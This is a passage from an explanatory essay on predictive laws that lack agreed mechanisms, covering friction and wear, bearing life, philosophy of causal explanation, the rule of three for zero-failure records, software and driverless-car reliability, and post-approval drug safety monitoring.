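Temperature usually has little effect on friction, but ice is an exception. Bowden reports a coefficient of about 0.03 for skates and skis, and friction five or six times higher at −140°C than at 0°C. He suspected that skis melt a little ice and slide on the water. If pressure caused the melting, a brass ski should slide better than one of ebonite, a hard rubber, because brass would carry heat from the air to the ice. If heat from rubbing caused it, brass should do worse because it would carry that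 heat away. At low temperatures brass did worse, so Bowden recommended edges that conduct heat poorly. The mechanism is still disputed. In 2025 Achraf Atila, Sergey Sukhomlinov and Müser reported simulations in which sliding produced a slippery, disordered layer on very cold ice without melting it.

### Archard's law of wear

In 1953 the British engineer John Archard published the formula that engineers still use to estimate wear:

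volume worn away = K × load × distance ÷ hardness

The hardness is that of the softer surface, and K, the wear coefficient, is measured. Suppose a part slides 10 km over a surface with a hardness of 2 GPa, pressing on it with a force of 100 N. Load times distance is a million newton-metres, and dividing by the hardness gives 500,000 mm³. Multiplying by K gives the volume lost, which is 500 mm³ if K is one in a thousand but only 0.05 mm³ if K is one in ten million. Spread over 1 cm², the first loss would be 5 mm deep and the second 0.0005 mm.

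Archard's law is based on the same picture of touching peaks. Load divided by hardness gives the real contact area, and as the surfaces slide, old contacts break and new ones form. If every contact broke off a particle about its own size, K would be roughly a third. It is much smaller because nearly all contacts break without shedding any material. *Analytical Model of the Evolution of Surface Topography During Sliding Wear* (2025) therefore defines K as the probability that a contact produces debris.

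*Rubber Wear* (2025) puts the measured range of K at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹, a factor of a million, and notes that its origin still needs a microscopic explanation. The values below come from dry sliding tests by Archard and Wallace Hirst in the 1950s, mostly against tool steel.

| Material | K |
|---|---|
| Mild steel on mild steel | 7 × 10⁻³ |
| Hard tool steel | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ferritic stainless steel | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
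| Acrylic (PMMA) | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Polythene | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Polythene has a wear coefficient K a thousand times lower than that of hard tool steel, although it is far softer, so hardness alone can't predict K. The chance that a contact sheds a particle depends on how strongly the surfaces stick, what films cover them, how large the contacts are and whether earlier passes have weakened the material. Shedding is very rare, and small changes in these conditions can change its probability many times over, so engineers look up K in tables of test results or measure it themselves.

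A rough value of the wear coefficient K can be enough to compare designs. *Durability-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization of the Jansen Linkage* (2026) applies Archard's law to the joints of a mechanical walking leg, using only an order-of-magnitude K for steel on steel. The improved design had 56% less wear than the original, and K cancels out of that comparison because it was the same for both designs. The value of K would matter a great deal for predicting how many months the leg would last.

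K can also change while a machine is running. New parts wear quickly at first as their roughest peaks break off, then more slowly, and later wear may speed up again. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) notes that Archard's law assumes an unchanging surface and adds equations in which wear roughens the surface and the added roughness speeds up wear.

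The most dangerous change is a sudden jump from mild to severe wear. Under mild wear, metal surfaces keep a protective layer of oxide and shed fine powder. If the load or speed passes a critical value, the layer breaks down faster than it can re-form, and bare metal tears out in larger pieces. The wear coefficient K can then rise a hundredfold or more. Engineers can't predict the critical value from measurements of mild wear, so they have to find it by testing.

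### Wear from atoms upwards

For decades researchers disagreed on what happens when two peaks collide. The physicist Ragnar Holm proposed in 1946 that sliding removes atoms one by one, while Archard thought that whole particles break off. Experiments on larger surfaces produced particles, but in computer simulations of atoms the peaks only smeared flat until the surfaces welded together.

Aghababaei, Warner and Molinari (2016), in *Critical length scale controls adhesive wear mechanisms*, simulated simplified materials whose hardness they could vary without changing stiffness. They found that small contacts smeared, while large ones cracked at the base and released a particle that rolled between the surfaces.

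They explained the difference by comparing two energies. A strained contact stores elastic energy in proportion to its volume, while breaking off a particle costs energy in proportion to the area of the new surfaces. If a contact is twice as wide, it stores eight times the energy, but breaking it off costs only four times as much. Above a critical size, the stored energy is enough:

critical size = shape factor × surface energy × stiffness ÷ strength²

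The critical size is hundreds of nanometres in ceramics and tens of micrometres in metals. Most earlier simulations were too small to produce a particle. The team also checked the formula against published experiments in which researchers had rubbed the tip of an atomic force microscope on a surface, and it predicted the type of wear correctly in almost all of them. These experiments are stronger evidence than the simulations because the team had not designed the materials.

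Later studies extended the idea. *Adhesive wear mechanisms in the presence of weak interfaces* (2019) adds that weakly stuck contacts can slip without damage, which helps explain why even dry surfaces may wear slowly. *Adhesive wear and interaction of tangentially loaded micro-contacts* (2019) proposes that severe wear can arise when large contacts lie close together, because tearing out one big particle beneath several of them can take less energy than releasing separate small ones.

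Researchers have also found that a simple wear rule for large surfaces does not always hold for a single particle. The German engineer Theodor Reye proposed in 1860 that the volume worn away is proportional to the work done against friction. *Breakdown of Reye's theory in nanoscale wear* (2022) reports simulations in which a particle's volume grew faster than the work needed to detach it. According to the paper's theory, four times the work releases a particle with eight times the volume.

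None of this has replaced the tables of K. *A parameter-free mechanistic model of the adhesive wear process of rough surfaces* (2020) comes closest, since it calculates a wear rate from material properties and surface shape without fitting anything to wear data. The general pattern of its results was promising, but testing the numbers required better-controlled experiments. The atomic simulations also leave out most of the oxide, lubricant and dirt found in a real machine, which strongly affect K.

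### Designing for parts that wear out

Engineers choose a friction coefficient from the measured range according to which error would be dangerous. They use the low end for a car's brakes, which have to stop the car even when friction is low, and the high end for a motor that has to start a machine. New engines and gearboxes often go through a run-in, a period of gentle running, so that the fast early wear happens under light loads. Mechanics can then change the oil to remove the debris.

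For ball bearings, manufacturers state how many they expect to fail. Even a well-oiled bearing eventually develops cracks from repeated loading, and flakes break off its surface. Identical bearings in the same test can differ in life by a factor of ten or more, so an average would be a poor guide. Manufacturers instead give the life that 90% of bearings should reach, following a method that the Swedish engineers Gustaf Lundberg and Arvid Palmgren published in 1947:

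rated life in millions of turns = (load rating ÷ load)³

The load rating is the load at which 90% of bearings would last a million turns. A bearing rated at 30 kN and carrying 3 kN has a rated life of a billion turns, or about 11,000 hours at 1,500 turns a minute. Doubling the load cuts this to about 1,400 hours. The formula applies to bearings that are clean, properly fitted and well lubricated.

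One bearing in ten is expected to fail before reaching its rated life. In a machine with ten such bearings, the chance that all of them reach it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Where a failure would be serious, designers specify a larger bearing or earlier replacement. Replacing bearings after roughly a quarter of their rated life reduces the expected share of failures to 1%.

Mechanics can also look for wear before a part fails. Many brake pads have a metal tab that squeals against the disc when the pad wears thin. Damaged bearings vibrate in recognisable patterns, and magnetic plugs in aircraft engines collect steel particles from the oil. These checks work if wear is slow enough for someone to notice it and replace the part in time.

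On 31 January 2000 Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California, killing all 88 people on board. The aircraft's horizontal tail was adjusted by a large screw turning in a nut, and the nut's threads had worn away. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the threads had too little grease and had worn much faster than expected. The airline had lengthened the time between greasings and between wear inspections. The longer inspection interval left enough time for a poorly greased nut to wear through before the next check.

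## Predictive laws without mechanisms, and practices without laws

People say that nobody knows how lithium or friction works, but the effects of friction are easier to predict. An engineer who has measured a coefficient of friction can calculate how hard a brake must press on a wheel, while a psychiatrist has no way to calculate whether lithium will help the next patient. It therefore helps to ask of each practice both whether a formula predicts the outcome in a new case and whether researchers agree on the mechanism.

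### Sorting the six practices

| Practice | Formula for a new case? | Agreed mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow | Yes for pipes, unreliable for separated flow | Equations known, but usually too hard to solve |
| Friction and wear | Yes, once someone has measured the constants | Yes for why friction grows with load, not for the size of the constants |
| General anaesthesia | Roughly, for a drug's potency | Not for loss of consciousness |
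| Lithium | For the blood level, not for who benefits | Not for the effect on mood |
| Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) | No, only dose rules from trials | No, several rivals |
| Paracetamol | For the risk after an overdose, not for pain relief | Yes for liver damage, not for pain relief |

Turbulence comes closest to having an explanatory theory. Its situation resembles that of chemistry as the physicist Paul Dirac saw it in 1929. *Reduction to the Fundamental* quotes him as saying that the laws chemistry depends on were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were far too complicated to solve. Lithium and ECT are different, because researchers don't yet know which of the many changes in the brain an equation would need to include.

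Paracetamol shows why the questions need separate answers for benefit and harm. Doctors have an antidote based on how the drug damages the liver, but how it relieves pain is still disputed. Knowing a mechanism doesn't always provide a formula, though, and doctors had to use patients' outcomes to draw the treatment line on the overdose chart.

### Gaps in a mechanism

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms as things linked by activities. In a diagram of a mechanism, such as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity such as binding or pumping. If nobody can say what an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap there.

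The explanations of the six practices have gaps in different places. Biochemists can describe the main steps by which a paracetamol overdose kills liver cells. For the anaesthetic propofol, they can describe the early steps, in which the drug acts on a receptor and makes nerve cells less active, but not how this reduced activity causes unconsciousness. They have identified many effects of lithium, but nobody has traced any of them through to a change in mood.

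Machamer and colleagues also argue that a mechanism need not involve a law. For instance, no law describes how proteins bind to stretches of DNA, yet biologists explain a great deal by describing such binding.

### Laws that describe and laws that explain

In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that the laws of physics that explain the most are poor descriptions of what happens. The law of gravity gives the force between two masses. If the masses also carry electric charge, the actual force is different, and between an electron and a proton the electrical force is so much stronger that gravity hardly matters. Physicists can make the law true by adding "if no other forces are at work", but then it does not cover most of the situations they want to explain.

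Cartwright contrasts these fundamental laws with phenomenological laws, which are close to what engineers call empirical laws. An example is Fick's law of 1855, which relates how fast a substance spreads through a mixture to how steeply its concentration changes. In principle, physicists should be able to derive such flows from the motion of molecules, but the equations are usually too complex. An engineering colleague of Cartwright's estimated that the available methods could not handle 90% of engineering systems. Engineers therefore use Fick's law and similar old formulas for heat and electric current.

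The philosopher Hoefer defends the traditional view that true fundamental laws govern matter everywhere. Cartwright later told The Philosophers' Magazine, in the interview *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, that she had attacked the truth of certain very abstract principles and had not meant to attack realism. Engineers don't have to settle this dispute, because they need measured numbers either way.

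### How far a relation holds

A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses this example to separate relations that only predict from relations that also explain. He calls the push an intervention, meaning a change to one quantity that could affect a second only through the first. A relation can explain if it still holds under at least some interventions. The range of changes under which it holds is its "domain of invariance".

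The Meyer–Overton law predicts an anaesthetic's potency from its solubility in oil. Lengthening an alcohol's molecule makes it larger as well as more soluble, so it doesn't change solubility alone. That is probably why the law fails for the longest alcohols.

Woodward takes another example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 imagined someone testing a car on a flat, dry road. The tester could find a precise formula relating the accelerator pedal's position to the car's top speed, and use it to drive. But as Haavelmo wrote, the formula "leaves the whole inner mechanism of a car in complete mystery". It might fail as soon as any part of the car changed, and a hill or a headwind would also make it inaccurate. Someone who understood engines could work out what these changes would do.

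Woodward still counts the pedal formula as an explanation, though a shallow one, because within its limits a driver can use it to work out correctly how a different pedal position would have changed the speed. On his account, an explanation is deeper the more such questions it can be used to answer. This seems right, and it means the line between a fitted formula and a theory is less sharp than the names suggest.

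His comparison of two gas laws shows how much the extra depth can improve predictions. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature. Van der Waals's formula adds one constant for the size of the molecules and another for the attraction between them. For 44 g of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 24-litre container, the ideal law gives a pressure of 1.026 atmospheres and van der Waals's formula gives 1.021. If a piston squeezes the gas into 0.2 litres, the ideal law gives 123 atmospheres and van der Waals's formula gives 67, which is much closer to the real pressure.

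Someone who had tested the ideal gas law only near atmospheric pressure would have seen almost no error, and could not have told from the formula that it might be wrong by nearly a factor of two under other conditions. Someone who knew that molecules take up room and attract each other could have expected such errors without testing for them, but would still have needed measurements to find the two constants.

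### Whether a predictive law is enough

Engineers have good reason to be satisfied with a predictive law, because they need numbers to design things. They can use a measured coefficient of friction to work out how large to make a brake, but they can't do that just from knowing that friction comes from tiny joints between surfaces.

The engineers William Durand and E. P. Lesley obtained such numbers for aircraft propellers at Stanford University. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) describes how they systematically varied the blade's shape, the air speed and the rotation speed to see which propellers performed best. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* extended their 1917 work with 16 more model propellers that differed in form, blade section or pitch ratio (roughly, how far a propeller would screw itself forward in one turn, divided by its diameter). A designer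 could use the results without a complete theory of propellers.

Walter Vincenti, an engineer who became a historian of engineering, made these tests a case study of how engineers acquire knowledge. Durand and Lesley also used theory. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, they examined how closely their measurements matched calculations that treated each part of a blade as a small wing. Designers need such comparisons because even a theory that explains a great deal is of limited use to them if it gives the wrong numbers. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes it as a general practice for engineers to run experiments to find out how well a theory will serve them in design.

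People who use a fitted law can go outside the range where it holds without noticing. Fick's law works well in a mixture at a uniform temperature. If one side is warmer, the temperature difference can also make a substance move (the Soret effect), and Fick's formula has no term for this. Cartwright points out that each of these flow laws holds only while a single kind of cause is acting, and real processes often involve several.

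Engineers can find by experiment where a formula fails and correct it, but only for the conditions they test. For the Soret effect, physicists heated one side of a mixture, measured the extra flow and added a term to the formula. This correction applies only to that combination of causes, and Cartwright finds no general method for working out the others. Engineers can also find a formula's limits only for the variables they think to vary. They could have tested water pipes at every speed and roughness without learning that a few parts per million of a polymer would halve the friction.

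A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu shows how easily people can miss a variable. The programme gave food, health care and advice to mothers and young children, and severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) attributes the difference to family life. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, mothers-in-law often ran the kitchen, and families used the project's food to replace meals rather than add to them. Children in the two places presumably needed much the same nutrients, so a better understanding of digestion would not have revealed the problem.

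The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of variables. The pressure lost in each metre of a pipe depends on the fluid's speed, density and viscosity, and on the pipe's diameter and roughness. Testing five values of each in every combination would take 3,125 experiments. The equations of flow allow engineers to combine these five variables into two, the Reynolds number and the relative roughness, so testing five values of each takes only 25 experiments. Engineers could use the equations to decide what to measure even when they couldn't solve them. Psychiatrists have nothing similar for predicting lithium's benefit from a patient's age, genes, other illnesses and other drugs.

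### Whether medicine needs a mechanism

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that medical researchers normally need to establish both a correlation and a mechanism that accounts for it before they can say that one thing causes another. A correlation alone might be due to chance, bias or a shared cause. Williamson's *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019) gives the example of mobile phones. Two large studies linked the heaviest use to certain cancers, but there was little evidence of a mechanism. The International Agency for Research on Cancer therefore thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation, though it did not rule out a causal link.

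Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, objects that doctors rightly accept some treatments on clinical studies alone. His examples include general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes suppress the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Williamson answers that researchers have to show only that some mechanism exists, not what it is, and that good trials can sometimes show this. Howick finds this answer circular, because if a trial proves that there is a mechanism simply by showing an effect, the mechanism adds nothing to the evidence.

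Smoking is a difficult case for Russo and Williamson. In *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, Wilde (2022) argues that population studies had established smoking as a cause of lung cancer before anyone had established the mechanism. Britain's Royal College of Physicians accepted the link in 1962 and suggested restrictions on smoking in public places. The philosopher Donald Gillies has proposed a weaker requirement, that a mechanism need only be plausible.

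All six practices probably meet this weaker requirement, since a seizure or a dose of lithium could plausibly change a person's mood somehow. But a doctor who knows only that a mechanism exists can't tell whether a treatment will work in a new kind of patient. For that, Williamson argues, researchers need evidence that the mechanisms are similar in the people they have tested and those they haven't.

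IARC has used evidence of how chemicals cause cancer to decide whether results from animals apply to people. It classed benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot and tobacco smoke, as a cause of human cancer although no study had compared people's exposure to it with their rates of cancer. Experiments had shown how it causes cancer in animals, and there was excellent evidence that the process is similar in humans. IARC did not draw the same conclusion about d-limonene, a substance in citrus peel that causes cancer in male rats, because the damage depends on a protein that only male rats have.

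These judgements can change as researchers learn more. DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics, causes liver tumours in rats and mice. In 2000 IARC lowered its rating of the danger to people because the tumours seemed to arise in a way irrelevant to humans. It raised the rating again in 2011, after researchers found other pathways, some of which matter in humans.

A plausible mechanism can also mislead doctors. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats, which doctors associated with sudden death. Certain drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. Researchers tested this in a trial and stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after ten months. By then, 4.5% of the patients taking them had died of cardiac arrest or a disturbed heart rhythm, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but they also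 had an effect that doctors hadn't expected.

### Two drugs and an untested patient

Suppose two new drugs reduce the risk of stroke equally well in large, careful trials, with the same side effects. All the patients were between 18 and 65. Pharmacologists know that drug A works by blocking an enzyme, but they don't know how drug B works. A doctor has to choose between them for a woman of 85.

As an example of this danger, Howick and colleagues cite the anti-inflammatory drug benoxaprofen, which was effective in trials of people aged 18 to 65 but killed a significant number of elderly patients once doctors began to prescribe it.

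The trials give the doctor no reason to prefer either drug. But with drug A, she can find out whether women of 85 still make the enzyme and whether it still contributes to strokes at that age. If her patient has none of the enzyme, the drug should not work and she can rule it out. If the patient has a normal amount, the doctor has some reason to expect a benefit. With drug B, she can rely only on the general resemblance between older and younger people. A 61-year-old's body is probably much like a 59-year-old's, but the resemblance is weaker at 85.

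The philosopher Daniel Steel called one difficulty with this reasoning the "extrapolator's circle". To be sure that drug A works the same way in old people, researchers would apparently need to know already how it affects them, and would then hardly need the trials in younger people. Steel's solution is to compare only the steps most likely to differ between the groups. Howick and colleagues doubt that this is reliable, because researchers often overlook important mechanisms. A second process, present only in the new group, could also cancel the effect. In the early twentieth century, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that cholesterol in food damages the arteries of rabbits, but rats on such a diet did not develop the disease.

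The doctor's advantage with drug A is therefore real but limited, and it lies mainly in predicting benefit. If drug A harmed older patients, the cause might be unrelated to the enzyme. For example, their kidneys might remove the drug too slowly, so that it built up in the blood. Pharmacologists can study how a drug leaves the body without knowing how it works, as they have with lithium. For a patient of 85, knowing how the drug leaves the body could matter more than knowing the name of the enzyme. If pharmacologists knew this only for drug B, the doctor could reasonably choose drug B, start with a low dose and measure the level in her patient's blood.

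## How much safety a record of past use can show

People who can't explain why a practice works can still count how often they have used it and how often it has failed. Even if it has never failed, it may still carry some risk, and statisticians can calculate how large that risk could be. Their calculation relies on assumptions about the uses, which they can't confirm from the count alone.

### The rule of three

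Suppose a surgeon has done an operation 300 times and no patient has died. The risk of death could still be 1 in 1,000, because about three-quarters of surgeons with that risk would have no deaths in 300 operations. It can't plausibly be 1 in 20, because 300 operations without a death would then be almost impossible.

To find the limit between believable and unbelievable risks, let p be the chance that a single use fails. If the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject values of p that would make the observed record less than 5% likely, so the limit is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

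highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought to doctors' attention in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it when n is above 30. They wrote for surgeons who were reporting no deaths or even no complications during the boom in keyhole surgery.

| Uses without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
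|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

About 3,500 people took part in modafinil's safety tests. If none of them suffered a particular harm, the upper limit on its rate is about 1 in 1,200, so the drug could still cause that harm in more than 800 of every million users.

The rule covers only perfect records. After one failure the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and after two to 6.3 ÷ n. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of these limits gives a result that is too pessimistic. For example, two operations with 300 successes each both have a limit of 1%, and adding these gives 2% for a patient who needs both. But if the combined risk were really 2%, the chance of both perfect records would be only about 0.25%, far below the 5% that the rule allows.

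### Shared causes

Failures often have a shared cause, such as a badly trained team or a contaminated batch. In that case, many uses may provide little more evidence than a few. If the uses fall into groups of m, and r is the correlation between uses in the same group, then

effective number of uses = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The correlation r is 0 if uses in a group are independent, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which correlation multiplies by 1 + (m − 1) × r. Combining the formula with the rule of three gives only a rough guide, but the effect of correlation is large. The table assumes 30,000 uses without a failure, 100 in each of 300 hospitals.

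| Correlation r | Effective number of uses | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 15,100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | about 2,750 | 1 in 920 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

If all the uses share a cause, they form a single group and m equals n. The effective number then can't exceed 1 ÷ r, however long the record. With a correlation of 0.01, 3 million uses would count as only about 100 independent uses.

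A perfect record also can't reveal r, because r describes how failures cluster and the record contains none. People have to estimate r from what they know about the things the uses have in common.

Engineers have tried to avoid shared failures in software by asking separate teams to write the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed how much this relies on the versions failing independently. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found many more joint failures than independence would produce. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for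 Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) attributes this partly to some inputs being hard for every programmer.

### Different users, late harms and new conditions

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the average risk, but a low average may hide a high risk for a few people. If one person in 1,000 is unusually vulnerable, a record of 30,000 users includes only about 30 such people. Even if none of them came to harm, their risk could be as high as 1 in 10.

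The epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause a life-threatening skin reaction. In 2004 researchers in Taiwan found the same gene variant in all 44 patients they studied with this reaction, but in only 3 of 101 patients who had taken the drug safely. The variant is fairly common among Han Chinese people and very rare among Europeans. A long and accurate record of the drug's use in Europe could therefore have greatly understated the risk in Taiwan.

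A record can also be too short. Suppose a drug causes a cancer that takes ten years to appear. If 30,000 people have taken the drug but only 600 started at least ten years ago, only those 600 count as evidence about the cancer. If none of them has developed it, the upper limit on the risk is 1 in 200, fifty times the limit calculated from all 30,000.

Something similar happened with growth hormone extracted from the pituitary glands of corpses. From 1963 a US national programme gave it to about 7,700 people, mostly children who were not growing properly. The programme stopped in 1985, after several young men who had received the hormone died of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The disease typically appeared more than ten years after treatment began, and more than thirty recipients eventually died of it. The cases were not independent either, because laboratories processed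 many glands together and one infected gland could contaminate a whole batch.

Future use may also differ from the use on record. Paracetamol's first decade on mass sale included few overdoses, so doctors learned little about its danger to the liver. Finally, someone has to recognise and count the failures, which can be difficult even when they are deaths. The number of deaths caused by ECT, for example, is disputed.

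### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers face an extreme version of this problem with aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, so the requirement is less excessive than it sounds. To demonstrate that rate by the rule of three, engineers would need three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

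Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A computer that barely met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Testing can take less time for programs that rarely run. If a program received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could in theory test it to the same standard in about 16 days. But a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second.

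Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a program will keep working if the only thing known about it is that it has run for some time without failing. They calculated that

chance of lasting another t hours = hours so far ÷ (hours so far + t)

A program with 1,000 failure-free hours has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million hours. The exact numbers depend on how one represents initial ignorance of the failure rate, but no reasonable choice makes 1,000 failure-free hours strong evidence that the program will last another million.

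Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the most frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. In one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't assume the old record applies to the repaired program.

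Faster computers have since allowed much longer simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but note that engineers must then trust the simulator and the program that checks the answers. They also reject a single numerical limit for all software, since a few lines of code in a nuclear safety system are easier to test than an air traffic control network. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

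### Counting miles

Driverless cars need a less demanding record, but it is still very long. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars killed people at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

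Crashes are much more common than deaths, so researchers can estimate their rate sooner. On a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant took the report's graph to mean that driverless cars would need about a million crash-free miles to show that they match human drivers. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the driverless cars would have to face the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and face each condition as often.

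Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In its own analysis of five metropolitan areas, Waymo found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

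This is strong evidence of fewer injuries in the places where the cars drive. The evidence about deaths is weaker, because human drivers at the national rate would cause only about three deaths over that distance. According to Quartz (2026), analysts note that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not apply to country roads.

### Adding other evidence

The rule of three uses only the count, but engineers often know something about a system before testing it. With Bayesian statistics, they can express this knowledge as a starting probability and update it as results arrive.

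*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose engineers are 90% confident before road tests that their cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. To be cautious, they assume that if they are wrong, the cars are slightly less safe than human drivers, which is the hardest kind of failure to detect. The initial odds are therefore 9 to 1 in favour of the safe design.

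After 69 million miles, the safe design would have a 99% chance of a record without deaths, and the worse one a 47% chance. A record without deaths multiplies the odds that the cars have the safe design by 99 ÷ 47, or about 2.1, and raises them to 19 to 1. The engineers can then be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, after driving a quarter of the 275 million miles. If they had started with 10% confidence, they would have needed 476 million miles.

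The result is only as reliable as the initial confidence, and it becomes less favourable if people die. After 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' cautious method required about 79 billion miles to show that cars were 20% safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion in Kalra and Paddock's analysis.

Updating the driving software raises a similar question, as does replacing an AI model, which developers do every few months. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death if engineers are 99% sure it is no worse than the old one, and 170 million if they are only 80% sure.

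An analyst who claims to know nothing about the failure rate beforehand still has to choose how to represent that ignorance, and the choice affects the estimate. After 300 uses without a failure, one standard method gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 302, and another gives 1 in 602. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information and stating the remaining uncertainty openly. That seems right, as long as the people who profit from a system aren't the only ones who judge how strong the information is.

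### How regulators find rare harms of drugs

Drug regulators expect trials to miss rare harms, so they keep monitoring treatments after approval. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported on 222 new treatments that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 later had a safety problem serious enough for the agency to issue a new warning or for the treatment to leave the market. The first such problem typically emerged about four years after approval.

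Regulators get some of their information from spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers describe harms they think a drug may have caused. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 to collect these reports, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Analysts look for a harm that makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. If liver failure accounts for 20 of every 1,000 reports about one drug but 2 of every 1,000 about other drugs, they investigate.

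Reports of suspected side effects can reveal very rare harms, because they cover everyone who takes the drug. But regulators can't calculate a risk from them without knowing how many harms went unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that typically about 94% of harmful reactions went unreported. Publicity about a drug can also greatly increase the number of reports when the risk hasn't changed.

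A register that lists everyone who takes a drug lets doctors calculate the risk of the harms it records. The antipsychotic clozapine can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection, so American patients had to join a register and have regular blood tests. In its first five years, the register recorded 382 cases of severe white-cell loss among 99,502 patients, and 12 deaths. A register may still miss harms that nobody thought to record or that appear after patients have left it.

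In cohort studies, researchers use health records to compare people who took a drug with similar people who did not. This lets them detect an increase in a common illness, which spontaneous reports often miss. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. Older people often have heart attacks anyway, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient had one.

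David Graham and colleagues studied the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan and found about three times the usual odds of serious heart disease among people on high doses of rofecoxib. They presented this result in August 2004. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug the following month, after a randomised trial in which 46 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on a placebo. Cohort studies can mislead if the people who took a drug differed from the others in ways the records don't show. They also can't reveal a harm that takes longer to appear than the records cover.

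### What a mechanism would add

Knowing how something works can give people reason to expect that future cases will resemble past ones, or that they will differ. Littlewood and Strigini list design methods based on a well-understood theory among the things that justify confidence in an untested machine. Engineers can build a bridge to carry much more than its expected load because they understand how load leads to collapse. They can rarely do the same with software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs rather than from too much of any one thing.

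Knowing the source of a harm can save years of waiting for a safety record, as it did with growth hormone. In October 1985 the FDA approved a version made by bacteria. Doctors had no ten-year record for it, but they knew that it contained no human tissue and so could not carry the infection spread by hormone taken from corpses. They still had to follow the people who took it to find out whether it had other long-term effects.

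## The conditions under which these practices stayed safe

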